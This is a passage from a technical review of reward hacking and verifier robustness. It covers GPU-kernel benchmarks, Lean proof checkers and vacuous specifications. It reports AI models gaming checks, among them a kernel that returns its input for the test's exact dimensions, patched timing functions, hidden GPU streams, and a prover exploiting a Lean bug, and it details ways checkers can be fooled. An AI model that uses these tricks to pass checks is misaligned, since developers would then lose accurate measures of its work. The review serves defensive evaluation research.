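| Baseline kernel | There is none, and PyTorch does the work | No |
| Forgotten kernel | The program defines it but never calls it | No |
| Ghost optimization | The call is in a branch that never runs | Yes |
| Unused output | The kernel runs, but the program discards its result | Yes |
| Identity kernel | The kernel copies PyTorch's result without changing it | Yes |
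| No-op kernel | The kernel adds zero or multiplies by one | Yes |

Five of the six would satisfy a rule that a kernel must appear somewhere in the text. Tehrani and colleagues therefore start with a reachability analysis, which parses the program and lists its kernels. Starting from the class that the harness calls, it collects every name the class mentions, follows each name to its definition, and repeats until it finds no new names. If none of the collected names is a kernel's, the program gets a reward of 0.

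As described, this procedure catches only the baseline and forgotten kernels. It follows names but doesn't check which branches run, so it accepts a ghost optimization even in simple cases that a tool could catch.

Data-flow analysis could catch an unused output by tracing the returned value backwards to see whether it depends on the kernel. Identity and no-op kernels would still pass, because the returned value goes through them. To catch these, a check has to detect that adding zero or multiplying by one leaves a value unchanged.

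Tehrani and colleagues use GPT-5 as a judge to catch hacks that the reachability analysis misses. Its prompt lists the known hacks and includes a label for unfamiliar ones. They give no error rates when they describe the judge. Training also started from GPT-5, so the judge and the model being trained may share some blind spots.

### Exploits against the measurement

Some exploits take advantage of how the harness measures a program. In KernelBench's original harness, the reference ran first, and the new program could receive the same GPU memory for its output. A kernel that computed only part of the output could pass because the reference's correct values were still in memory for the rest. Baronio and colleagues fixed this by running the new program first. The safeguards in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* instead keep the reference output in separate memory until the comparison is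 finished. Either change removes the exploit without a rule about what the program's text can contain.

In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) had AI agents optimise kernels for 235 problems taken from modern AI models. They rejected 589 submissions (14.5% of the total) for reward hacking. The last row of the table is the remainder, assuming each submission counts under only one type.

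| Type | What the program does | Rejected | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision downgrade | Computes with less precise numbers and converts the result back | 259 | 6.4% |
| Monkey patching | Replaces a timing function with one that reports a shorter time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Stream injection | Puts work in a GPU queue that the timer doesn't watch | 100 | 2.5% |
| Reused output | Saves a correct result and returns it in the timed runs | 67 | 1.6% |
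| Other | Hides work in parallel threads, or computes correctly only once | 29 | 0.7% |

A ban on PyTorch operations wouldn't stop any of these, because the program may contain a genuine kernel. Lin and colleagues mostly watch the program run. Their harness counts active threads, confirms that the timing functions are still the originals, changes the inputs between trials and waits for unfinished work before stopping the timer. An LLM judge also reads every submission for disguised exploits, and a human reviews any program that might become the new baseline.

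The 14.5% is the share of all submissions that the checks rejected. It isn't a false accept or false reject rate, and it doesn't show how many of the 589 were honest. The largest class is also the least clearly defined. Lin and colleagues allow lower precision when the input and output types match and the result stays within a tight tolerance, so the choice of tolerance partly determines how many programs count as hacks.

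The harness also restricts legitimate programs. It bans multiple streams (separate queues of GPU work) because they can keep work from being timed. But they also let programs run tasks in parallel, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that submissions may be unable to match a baseline that uses them this way. They accept this limitation because large kernels usually gain little from multiple streams.

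*CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for another type of AI chip, restricts such submissions without banning them, until its tools can reliably observe every stream. A submitted kernel may use legitimate low-level building blocks, but it gets credit for speed only if the tools observe it running on the chip. This requirement would catch a forgotten kernel or a ghost optimization whatever the program's text looked like, but an identity kernel might still pass because it does run.

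*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) instead tests kernels inside a complete AI framework. The programs that measure time and accuracy run in separate processes, so a kernel can't alter them.

### A 374-fold speedup from doing nothing

ReLU is one of the simplest operations in KernelBench. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. The benchmark's test inputs for it were random numbers between 0 and 1, so the correct output always equaled the input.

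Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 had exploited this. Its program checked whether the input's dimensions matched the test's, 4,096 by 393,216. If they did, the program returned the input unchanged. Otherwise, it ran a working CUDA kernel. The harness accepted the program and reported a 374-fold speedup, the highest in the benchmark.

A shortcut like this needs only a size comparison and a return statement, so a check for what Kevin bans would find nothing. An analysis that follows names would also accept the program, because one branch calls a genuine kernel. The program would also pass tests on arrays of other sizes, because it computes those correctly.

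Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the dimensions and changed the values. They ran each program on the original inputs and on the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. With the signs reversed, the correct ReLU output is all zeros, but GPT-5.5's program returned the negative numbers and failed.

On 35 of the 250 problems (14%), at least one of the seven models tested produced a kernel that passed the ordinary test but failed a changed one. Some of these failures were bugs rather than cheating. One GPT-5.5 kernel calculated a variance by subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which lost too much precision when the inputs were large. GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, partly because of the changed tests but mostly because the kernels were compared with a faster PyTorch setting.

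Banning code that depends on the input's size would be a poor fix, because genuine kernels often rely on fixed sizes. On one problem, Kevin's kernel went from 1.19 to 1.93 times PyTorch's speed after the model hard-coded one of the convolution's dimensions. Zhang and colleagues consider this kind of specialisation legitimate, so they did not change the sizes in their tests.

They then had two LLM judges review the 453 kernels that were still faster than PyTorch. Both judges flagged the same six. A manual review found that four were hacks and two were legitimate programs with fixed loop sizes. The changed tests had therefore missed at least four hacks, and rejecting every kernel the judges flagged would have thrown out two legitimate ones. To deal with the four hacks, the researchers removed the test inputs and dimensions from the prompt and had the models write new programs. None of the earlier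 hacks still worked.

Changing the inputs doesn't help when the problem itself is defective. Three KernelBench problems combine operations in a way that always gives zero, so a program that just returns zeros is correct on every input. Zhang and colleagues excluded these problems.

### Comparing speed with the hardware limit

A harness can also catch a program that skips the work by checking whether its reported speed is physically possible. A GPU can do only so many calculations per second and move only so many bytes. The running time must therefore be at least the larger of

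- the number of calculations divided by the GPU's calculation rate
- the number of bytes it must move divided by its memory bandwidth.

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab calculates the minimum time for multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices on an NVIDIA H100. The calculations need at least 0.138 milliseconds and the memory traffic at least 0.029 milliseconds, so a reported time below 0.138 milliseconds means something is wrong.

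The ReLU result fails the same test. The input contains about 1.6 billion four-byte numbers. Reading them and writing the results moves 12.9 gigabytes, which takes at least 2.7 milliseconds on the H200 that Zhang and colleagues used, with its memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second. For a 374-fold speedup to be genuine, PyTorch would have to take at least a second, but the Stanford lab timed PyTorch's ReLU in its revised benchmark at about 7 milliseconds on the slower H100.

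This test needs no list of exploits, but it can't detect a copied reference, whose runtime is well above the limit. The limit can also be wrong. Lin and colleagues calculate theirs from the data's dimensions, not its values, so it can miss legitimate savings, such as when the data contain many repeats. They treat a kernel that beats the limit as a reason to review both the kernel and the limit.

### Rules learned from live competitions

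The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab reports that new exploits keep appearing after its developers patch the known ones, and are often harder to detect. It recommends carefully inspecting any high-scoring program, but competitions with tens of thousands of entries can't inspect every program by hand. Participants can also study the evaluation code if it is public, and other researchers have since automated the search for new exploits in KernelBench.

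*We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, by Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, describes a system that combines several kinds of check for such competitions. The system, KernelGuard, applies expert-written rules to the code and compares reported speeds with conservative hardware limits. It also uses an LLM judge that can call tools to investigate a submission. When the judge is highly confident that it has found an exploit, KernelGuard turns the finding into a rule that takes little compute to run and that people can inspect.

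The researchers tested KernelGuard in three live competitions for kernels on AMD hardware, which received 182,798 submissions over 32 days. Hacks made up 3.45% of submissions before they added KernelGuard (4,889 of 141,800) and 0.37% afterwards (152 of 40,998).

This before-and-after comparison has no control group, so changes in who took part or how far the competitions had progressed could explain some of the drop. The figures also leave out any hack that nobody recognised, so the measured rate would fall even if participants had only switched to exploits that the checks couldn't detect. The two rates don't show how many honest submissions KernelGuard rejected, and each new rule could increase that number.

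## Checking formal proofs without trusting their text

Developers who check GPU kernels have to keep adding rules, partly because they don't agree on what counts as a genuine kernel. Formal proofs avoid this problem because fixed rules define exactly what a proof is. A program can apply those rules to any submission, including one written to fool it. Most of the remaining work is making sure the program receives the right statement and the whole proof.

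### Statements, proofs and the kernel

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematics as code that a computer can check. This file contains one finished theorem and one unfinished theorem:

```lean
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  simp

theorem add_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by
  sorry
```

The part before `:=` gives the theorem's name and statement, here that 0 + n = n for every natural number n, and the part after it gives the proof. `simp` is a tactic, a command that looks for a proof automatically. Lean turns the result into a proof term, which spells out every logical step. A small program called the kernel then checks whether each step follows Lean's rules.

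Neither the tactic nor the person or model that chose it has to be reliable. *Trace-Tree Magmas* (2026), which used Python programs to search for algebraic counterexamples, explains that a faulty search can miss a proof or produce a file that Lean rejects, but it can't make the kernel accept a false theorem.

The second theorem uses `sorry`, a placeholder that lets an author compile a file before finishing the proof. Lean prints a warning and records the gap as an axiom, a statement it accepts without proof. Authors can also declare their own axioms. Ordinary Lean proofs need at most three standard axioms, including the axiom of choice. A check should therefore establish that a submission proves the given statement and relies only on permitted axioms.

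No algorithm can determine for every mathematical statement whether it has a proof. But the submission has to include the proof, and checking a supplied proof is mechanical.

### Searching the text for "sorry" and "axiom"

A check that rejects any file containing "sorry" or "axiom" would reject a complete proof with the comment "no sorry left" or "this step uses the axiom of choice". It would accept a complete proof of a different, easier theorem. It would also accept a file that cites a lemma from another file where the lemma's proof is unfinished. According to *Validating a Lean Proof*, a chapter of the Lean Language Reference, Lean's editor also shows its usual sign of success, two blue ticks, even if a theorem depends on a lemma that uses `sorry`.

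Jiang, He and colleagues (2025), in *FATE*, a series of algebra benchmarks, combined a more careful text check with Lean itself.

| Layer | What it does | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Comment removal | Deletes all comments | Comments can no longer cause a false reject |
| Keyword scan | Rejects "axiom", "opaque", "unsafe" and "unsound" | Catches openly declared axioms, which Lean would compile |
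| Component match | Requires the problem's definitions and lemmas to appear unchanged and in order | Catches edits to the problem's definitions |
| Statement match | Requires the theorem's text to match the original exactly | Catches proofs of a different theorem |
| Lean check | Compiles the file and looks for errors and `sorry` | Catches invalid and missing steps |

The keyword scan leaves out `sorry` because Lean can tell the placeholder from the same letters elsewhere in the file. The last layer was necessary because, on one problem, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, used `sorry` and called this "admittedly cheating".

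The two matching layers reject a correct proof if the model has reworded or reordered part of the problem. This is a minor problem here, since the prompt tells the model to copy the statement exactly. A more serious weakness is that identical text can have different meanings, because a Lean file can introduce notation and definitions that change what a later line means.

Even rare false accepts would matter on a benchmark this hard. Jiang and colleagues gave each model 64 attempts per problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt passed. At the middle difficulty level, the best models solved 3 of 100 problems. If a check accepted one in a thousand defective proofs, and its errors were independent, a model that proved nothing would appear to solve about 6 of the 100 problems, since 1 − 0.999^64 is 6.2%.

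### The apply? bug

Compiling without errors was not always enough either. Before version 4.20.0, a bug could make Lean report success for a theorem that its kernel had never checked. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), an audit of five widely used Lean benchmarks, describes the bug. The tactic `apply?` searches the library for a useful lemma and can leave a hidden placeholder in the proof. Lean normally warns that such a theorem uses `sorry`. But if a certain kind of error occurred in the same theorem, Lean stopped before the kernel check and showed neither the error nor the warning.

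In *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors* (2 May 2025), Zhu reported that Lean's editor showed no error for a "proof" of a false statement. A text search for "sorry" finds nothing in such a file because the author never typed the word.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had already benefited from the bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three affected proofs among those claimed for the model, one for miniF2F, a benchmark of olympiad-level problems, and two for PutnamBench, which is based on a university competition. InfoQ (2025) reported that Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research organisation Epoch AI, had raised concerns about the PutnamBench proofs.

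The bug probably had little effect on the miniF2F score, which Rute (2025) expected to change by one solution, or less than a percentage point. But Rute found it suspicious that one way of triggering the bug was common in the output of the model's 7-billion-parameter version. One would expect this if training had rewarded the bypass.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained with reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". Three proofs are too few to support a claim about every loophole, and in some of the training runs on mathematics answers and short programs, models didn't exploit a check's faults. But the audit's advice doesn't depend on that claim. They recommend using a corrected version of Lean, listing the axioms behind each proof, and making the check as strict as possible when it provides the training reward.

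Lean 4.20.0 came out on 2 June 2025, according to the Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.20.0* (2025). FATE's evaluations used versions 4.13.0, 4.16.0 and 4.19.0, which all predate the fix. This doesn't show that any of the proofs it accepted were invalid. Some programs that run Lean did detect the problem. On Lean's forum, Rute, Baksys and Dos Santos (2025) reported that the Kimina Lean Server marked the affected PutnamBench proofs as incomplete.

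### Inspecting the environment and replaying it

Lean keeps a record, called the environment, of every definition, theorem and axiom in a file and its imports. A check can look up the required theorem in the finished environment, compare its statement with the original, and trace the axioms it depends on. This avoids most of the problems of a text search, because comments have no effect and `sorry` shows up as an axiom even if it comes from another file.

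A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean compiles it. Mathematicians use this feature to write new tactics, but such a program can also add a theorem to the environment without having the kernel check its proof. A check that only inspects the environment will accept that theorem as proven. A replay instead starts with a fresh environment and sends every declaration in the submission through the kernel, so an invalid proof fails however it got into the original environment.

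In *AXLE*, Xin, Schneidman and colleagues (2026) describe a check that inspects the environment without replaying it. AXLE is a cloud service from Axiom Math that has handled over 500 million requests. Its tool `verify_proof` rejects a submission that contains `sorry`, uses an axiom beyond the standard three, proves a different statement, or contains declarations marked as unsafe. The tool assumes that everything in the environment went through the kernel in the normal way. Axiom Math's documentation of *verify_proof* warns that a sufficiently creative adversary can exploit this assumption and that the company doesn't expect to remove the limitation. It recommends slower tools for code from untrusted sources.

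*Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026), a project that proves properties of blockchain programs, reports that Lean's command for listing a proof's axioms can miss some that the proof depends on through imported definitions. The project therefore uses its own script to trace every declaration's dependencies.

Replay can also miss invalid proofs. Rute, Van de Velde and Buzzard (2025) discussed why lean4checker, a tool that replays compiled files, didn't always catch the DeepSeek proofs. The theorem had probably never entered Lean's environment, so the replay didn't check it. Using the theorem in a later proof, or printing the axioms it depends on, would have exposed the problem. A check must therefore also confirm that the required theorem is in the environment.

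### SafeVerify and Comparator step by step

SafeVerify and Comparator both replay a proof and compare what it proves with a trusted statement. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones, and groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. For high-risk cases such as prize competitions, it recommends Comparator, which is maintained by the organisation that develops Lean.

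Two benchmarks from Epoch AI use these tools. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested models on 492 conjectures about integer sequences and used SafeVerify. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested them on 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and used Comparator. In both, a model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean and could run any command on its own copy of the software.

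1. The evaluators keep a trusted copy of the statement where the model can't change it.
2. They take only the Lean source file from the model's container (an isolated computing environment) and compile it elsewhere with a clean copy of Lean. If the model has altered its own copy of Lean or the library, the alteration stays behind. Compiling in isolation also limits what programs inside the file can do.
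3. The checker finds the required theorem in the compiled submission and confirms that its statement is identical to the trusted one. It also compares the definitions behind the statement, so a submission can't make the problem easier by redefining a term.
4. The checker traces the axioms behind the proof and rejects any beyond the standard three. A placeholder fails at this step even if "sorry" never appears in the source.
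5. The checker replays the submission through the kernel, ignoring the verdict from the original compilation.

According to its documentation, SafeVerify runs the replay first so the comparisons use only declarations the kernel has accepted, whereas Comparator replays the submission last.

The tools also differ in how they guard against malicious files. SafeVerify loads Lean's compiled files, but an attacker could craft one to exploit the program that loads it. Comparator avoids this by first converting the file into another format inside a sandbox, which restricts what a program can change. It also compiles the submission in a sandbox, according to its documentation, *Comparator*. SafeVerify leaves compilation to its users, so Adamczewski used separate containers for the model, the compiler and the checker. *h1* (2026), which describes an automated theorem prover, used SafeVerify partly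 because its computing environment didn't support Comparator's sandbox.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that Comparator doesn't address failures like the `apply?` bug, but this is hard to reconcile with its documented procedure. They report that Lean stopped before adding the theorem to the environment, and Comparator accepts a submission only if the required theorem is there and passes the kernel.

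One way to test such a check is to change the statement slightly and see whether the old proof still passes. *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026), a number theory paper, did this with two of its theorems. When 5811 was changed to 5812 in one constant of the trusted statement, Comparator rejected the proof.

### Errors and running times

Xin and colleagues ran all three checkers on 1,000 requests that AXLE had received from users, with a limit of ten minutes per request.

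| Checker | Replays the submission | Median time | Requests with a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `verify_proof` | No | 0.97 seconds | 100% |
| SafeVerify | Yes | 10.1 seconds | 99.9% |
| Comparator | Yes | 95.7 seconds | 93.8% |

AXLE and Comparator agreed on all 938 requests for which both gave a verdict, accepting 58 and rejecting 880. AXLE, the faster tool, therefore had no false accepts among the 880 submissions that Comparator rejected. If these were a random sample, AXLE's false accept rate on similar submissions would be below about 0.34% with 95% confidence.

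The result is less informative about training. AXLE's users were probably not trying to fool it, and Xin and colleagues confirm that someone can deliberately write a submission that passes `verify_proof` and fails the stricter tools. They also recommend AXLE for reinforcement learning, where a model may submit thousands of proofs per training step. A model trained this way could come across a bypass that ordinary users never would.

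A developer can reduce this risk by running the fast check first and sending only the proofs it accepts to the slow one. Together, the two checks wrongly accept no more proofs than the slow check would alone. In this sample, Comparator would have examined only 58 of the 938 submissions.

A token match can also be the first stage of a check. *Rózsa* (2026) describes a solver that searches its own candidate proofs for placeholders and forbidden commands before submitting them. An official judge running Lean makes the final decision, so the text search can't cause a false accept. The search might discard a good candidate, but the solver can look for another.

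The stricter tools sometimes reject correct proofs. SafeVerify rejected seven submissions that `verify_proof` accepted. All seven contained private helper lemmas, and Lean gives these lemmas internal names that depend on the file name. SafeVerify compared the internal names across two files with different names, so it reported the lemmas as missing.

Limits on time and memory cause false rejects too. Adamczewski first used SafeVerify to score Claude Opus 4.8 and counted 147 solved conjectures. Comparator, used for a second pass, accepted two more proofs, which SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of resources. But Comparator didn't confirm the solutions to five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect, so the total fell to 144.

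The axiom rule also rejects some honest proofs. Lean can settle a long calculation by running compiled code, which is faster than having the kernel work through every step. The proof then also depends on the compiler, and Lean records this as an extra axiom. The Lean Language Reference describes some uses of this feature as generally trustworthy, but a check that permits only the three standard axioms rejects them all.

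### What still has to be trusted

A proof that passes Comparator is only as reliable as

- Lean's logic and the kernel that implements it
- the checker's own code
- the sandbox, operating system and hardware
- the trusted statement and every imported definition it uses.

The kernel has had serious bugs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The file contained no `sorry`. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, it exploited an error in how the kernel handled one kind of data type. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report.

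Replaying a proof through the same kernel repeats any error the kernel makes. Comparator can therefore also run nanoda, a second kernel written independently in Rust. If both kernels must accept the proof, a false theorem gets through only if its proof can exploit a bug in each.

The trusted statement is harder to check, because someone has to judge whether the Lean code expresses the intended mathematics. A statement can also be true for the wrong reason, which makes its proof valid but worthless. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, reviewed all 18 statements that an automated process had translated. Most of the other statements came from a public library of formal conjectures. Adamczewski used the statements in *OEIS Open* without further review and thinks some are probably wrong.

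For questions without a fixed answer, Comparator lets a problem's author leave a definition blank for the submission to fill in, for example with "true" or "false". But a submission could fill the blank with a restatement of the question, and the proof that the two are equivalent would be trivial. The tool's documentation therefore requires an additional verifier, possibly a person, for every such problem.

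*FrontierMath Erdős* does not give models blanks to fill in. One of its problems is how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7. Adamczewski and Bloom turned the question into three conjectures, one for each number, so a model has to prove or disprove a fixed statement.

### Why exact checking is possible here

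Checks on proofs could be hardened further than checks on answers or GPU kernels because Lean's rules define exactly what counts as a proof of a statement, and Lean's kernel is a small program that applies them. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues or Lean's developers find a loophole, they can usually identify the step that let the proof avoid those rules and repair it.

The same kernel also works for every problem. Adamczewski and Bloom compare this with FrontierMath: Open Problems, an earlier benchmark that needed a separate checking program for each problem. In July 2026, its developers removed two problems because their checking programs didn't recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

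This check requires the producer to write the whole proof in Lean. Jiang and colleagues had mathematicians read the informal reasoning that models wrote before their Lean code. On FATE's middle level, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was correct for 71% of the problems, but it produced no acceptable Lean proof in 64 attempts at each problem. Some arguments also rely on known results that Lean's library doesn't yet contain, so the model would have to prove those first. For a developer who wants to know whether a model's mathematics is right, each correct argument that fails for these reasons is a false reject.

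## Vacuous specifications and how they are detected

A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but the proof is worthless if the statement it proves is trivially true. Program verifiers, which check programs against specifications, have the same weakness. A specification usually consists of a precondition that restricts the inputs and a postcondition that restricts the results. The verifier accepts a program if it can prove that every input satisfying the precondition leads to a result satisfying the postcondition.

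### Two useless programs that pass

Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, accepts both of these programs:

```dafny
method Discount(price: int, percent: int) returns (result: int)
  requires percent < 0 && percent > 100
  ensures 0 <= result <= price
{ result := price + 1000; }

method Sort(items: seq<int>) returns (result: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |result| ==> result[i] <= result[j]
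{ result := []; }
```

The precondition of `Discount` was presumably meant to require a percentage between 0 and 100, but it requires a number both below 0 and above 100. No such number exists, so the verifier has no inputs to check and would accept any body, including this one, which raises the price by 1,000.

The postcondition of `Sort` compares every pair of elements in the result. An empty list has no pairs, so it counts as sorted. The specification needs a second clause, `ensures multiset(result) == multiset(items)`, which requires the result to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. That clause alone wouldn't be enough either, because a program could satisfy it by returning its input unchanged.

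The specification of `Discount` is vacuous because its postcondition never applies. The specification of `Sort` is too weak because, although it rejects a program that returns [3, 1], it accepts some programs that don't sort. A specification can also be wrong, meaning it conflicts with the requirement. If the specification of `Sort` had included the second clause but had `>=` in place of the last `<=`, the verifier would reject programs that sort upwards and accept one that sorts downwards.

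A single specification can be too strong in one clause and too weak in another. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) describes one that a language model wrote and the verifier accepted. It was for a Java method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. The precondition is too strong because it excludes "+" and "~", which the method handles correctly. The postcondition is too weak because it covers only lowercase letters and requires only that the result be some capital letter, so a method that turned "b" into "Q" would satisfy it.

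No keyword separates these cases from sound specifications. Swapping the two comparison signs in the precondition of `Discount` gives a sensible range of 1 to 99 without changing a word. A text search for `ensures` does find specifications that have no postcondition. Misu and colleagues collected 14,936 specifications of Java methods that had passed a verifier, written by six language models and two older tools. Of these, 3,395 (22.7%) had no postcondition, and in 1,888 cases the output was just the original program with no specification. But a model can satisfy the text search by writing `ensures true`, which every program meets.

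### When the request never comes

Engineers who verify hardware have had a precise definition of vacuity since the 1990s, from work by Ilan Beer and colleagues and by Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi. *LASA* (Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues, 2025) restates that definition for language models that write security properties of chips.

The engineers use a model checker, a program that decides whether a formula holds on every possible run of a system. A standard example is "every request is eventually granted":

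G(request → F grant)

G means "at every moment" and F means "now or at some later moment". The formula holds in a system that never sends a request, even if the part that grants requests is broken or missing.

Suppose a system satisfies a formula. A part of the formula has no effect if we could replace it with any other formula and the system would still satisfy the result. The system satisfies the formula vacuously if at least one part has no effect. Nobody can try every replacement, but two are enough under a condition explained below. If the formula gets the same verdict with the part replaced by "true" and with it replaced by "false", the part has no effect. For the system without requests, the test of "grant" goes like this:

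1. Replacing "grant" with "true" gives G(request → F true), which holds in every system.
2. Replacing it with "false" gives G(request → F false). Since "false" never becomes true, this formula holds only if no request ever arrives. In this system none does, so it holds.
3. Both versions hold, so "grant" has no effect and the system satisfies the original formula vacuously.

If the system could send even one request, the second version would fail, and the test would show that "grant" matters.

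Two replacements are enough because making "grant" true at more moments can never turn the formula from true to false, and every other replacement lies between the extremes of "true" and "false". This reasoning works only if the part appears once, or affects the verdict in the same direction wherever it appears. For example, "once the alarm is on, it stays on" is written G(alarm → X alarm), where X means "at the next moment". The formula holds if we replace both occurrences of "alarm" with "true", and also if we replace both with "false", so the test would report that "alarm" has no effect. But the formula fails if we replace "alarm" with a light that blinks. Testing each occurrence separately avoids this mistake.

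Ankireddy and colleagues state the test for every formula, without this condition. But they also list a result showing that the question is co-NP-complete when a part occurs several times in a formula of CTL, a common temporal logic. If two replacements were always enough, the question could be answered in polynomial time, because checking a CTL formula takes only polynomial time.

The test can also flag a sound specification. Suppose a scheduler gives every client a turn at regular intervals, whether or not the client has asked. Replacing "request" with "true" gives G(F grant), which holds because the turns never stop. Replacing it with "false" gives a formula that always holds. Since "request" has no effect on the result, the scheduler satisfies the formula vacuously, even though it does what the engineers want.

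When a formula passes the test, the model checker can produce an interesting witness, which is a run on which the formula holds and every part of it matters. In the example, a witness is a run where a request arrives, a grant follows, and the grants would not have kept coming anyway. To find one, the engineer has the model checker try to prove that no such run exists. The counterexample it returns is the witness, which the engineer can read to check whether the system behaves as intended. But a witness doesn't show that the formula is strong enough, because a system that takes a year to grant each request also satisfies the formula.

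These methods are much older than language models, but developers who use models to write hardware properties have mostly left them out of their systems. Ankireddy and colleagues compare their system with eleven earlier ones and report that none of the earlier systems checks for vacuity.

### Looking for an input that satisfies the precondition

The replacement test works on programs too. If `Discount` still passes after someone changes its postcondition to `ensures false`, no input can satisfy its precondition, because a program that finishes can't make "false" true. A developer can also use a solver to look for an input that satisfies the precondition, or try inputs known to be valid.

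Misu and colleagues tried known inputs and found that many specifications from Houdini, one of the two older tools, were vacuous. The verifier accepted Houdini's specifications most often, for 94.2% of the methods in one benchmark and 66.9% in another, compared with 68.3% and 37.6% for the best language-model set-ups. But in 90.7% of Houdini's verified specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition rejected every valid input tried.

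This follows from how Houdini works. It fills in templates to produce many candidate clauses, then removes those that the verifier disproves. The verifier can disprove a postcondition, but it takes a precondition as given. Contradictory preconditions therefore accumulate until the specification excludes every input, and then every other clause passes. Any developer who repairs specifications until a verifier accepts them should expect some pressure toward vacuous ones, whether the specifications come from templates or a language model.

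A search for one satisfying input misses preconditions that can be satisfied but are far too narrow. If `Discount` required `percent == 0`, a solver would find the input 0 and report no problem. Misu and colleagues therefore test several valid inputs and record the share that the precondition accepts.

The search can also reject a sound specification. Programmers sometimes write `requires false` on purpose, to make the verifier prove that the program never calls a certain function. A solver can also run out of time before finding a satisfying input, even though one exists. For each known input, Misu and colleagues have the verifier try to prove that the precondition accepts it and, separately, that the precondition rejects it. If neither proof succeeds, they leave the input out of the score.

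### Verifying mutated programs

Checking that the precondition is satisfiable won't catch a specification like that of `Sort`, which applies to every input but requires too little. Mutation tools can help find such weaknesses. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change such as `<` in place of `<=`, and the verifier checks each copy against the original specification. If a changed copy still passes, the specification may be too weak.

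FormalBench, an earlier benchmark of Java specifications, uses the share of failing copies as a score. Misu and colleagues computed it for the method that swaps the case of letters, using 33 mutated copies:

| Specification | Share of mutated copies that fail |
|---|---|
| Empty (`ensures true`) | 0.09 |
| The language model's | 0.36 |
| The language model's, with its precondition repaired | 0.39 |
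| Exact postcondition for every branch | 0.94 |

The score ranks the specifications sensibly, but its absolute values are hard to interpret. The exact specification can't reach 1 because two of the mutated copies behave just like the original, so a developer who required a perfect score would reject a faultless specification. The empty specification scores above 0 because the verifier couldn't prove some range checks in the mutated code, which is unrelated to the specification. In a sample of 55 specifications, only 27% of the failures came from a postcondition that excluded the mutated behaviour, while 32% were timeouts and 40% were other verification failures. Still, the score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with two human raters' judgements of completeness, compared with 0.45 for the alternative measure that Misu and colleagues propose.

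Mutation also penalises deliberately loose specifications. Suppose a search function is allowed to return any position where a value occurs. A mutated copy that returns the last occurrence instead of the first is still correct, so a sound specification accepts it and loses points.

A more serious limitation is that mutation starts from the program as written. If the specification exactly describes the program's buggy behaviour, most mutated copies will fail the specification, and it will get a high score.

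### Negative tests

Tests can bring in information that doesn't come from the program. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) used them on 110 Dafny programs. They removed the specifications and other proof annotations but kept the code, the comments describing its purpose, and test cases with expected results. Language models then wrote the missing annotations, with up to nine rounds of repair based on the verifier's error messages.

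Dafny tries to prove the expected result of each of these tests from the specification alone, without running the test or using the body of the program. A test on `Sort` might assert that sorting [2, 1] gives [1, 2]. The weak postcondition would also allow [] or [7], so the verifier could not prove the assertion and the test would fail. A test also fails if the precondition is unsatisfiable, because the verifier must first prove that the test's input is allowed.

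Faria and colleagues show three postconditions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for a function that returns a position where a value occurs, or −1 if there is none. The verifier accepted the function's body with all three.

| Postcondition | Ordinary tests | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Allows any negative result below −1 | Fail | Too weak |
| Allows −1 or any position where the value occurs | Pass | None |
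| Allows −1 or only the first such position | Pass | Too strong |

The ordinary tests didn't catch the last of these because the code does return the first position. A negative test, which is a claim the verifier should be unable to prove, catches it. One such claim is that a search for 3 in [3, 2, 1, 3] must return position 0. The description also permits position 3, so a specification that lets the verifier prove this claim is too strong.

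The researchers used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together to obtain annotations that passed the verifier and the ordinary tests for 108 of the 110 programs (98.2%). They compared the generated specifications with expert ones by hand and judged 106 of 110 (96.4%) logically equivalent. Of the other four, three had a precondition that was too weak and one had a postcondition that was too strong. After the researchers added negative tests, Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four.

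The tests also made some correct specifications fail. For example, Dafny could not prove that 10 isn't prime until someone added the hint that 10 is divisible by 2. More than half of the programs needed a hint like this, often in the test code. Without the repair rounds, only 57.3% of the programs passed within five attempts.

Misu and colleagues got a much less favourable result with automatically generated negative tests. For each Java method, they took five inputs with their correct outputs and changed each output in up to five ways. For example, they raised or lowered an integer by one or two, or set it to zero. A good specification accepts the correct output and rejects the changed ones. Only 35.6% of the verified specifications accepted at least three quarters of the correct outputs and provably rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones.

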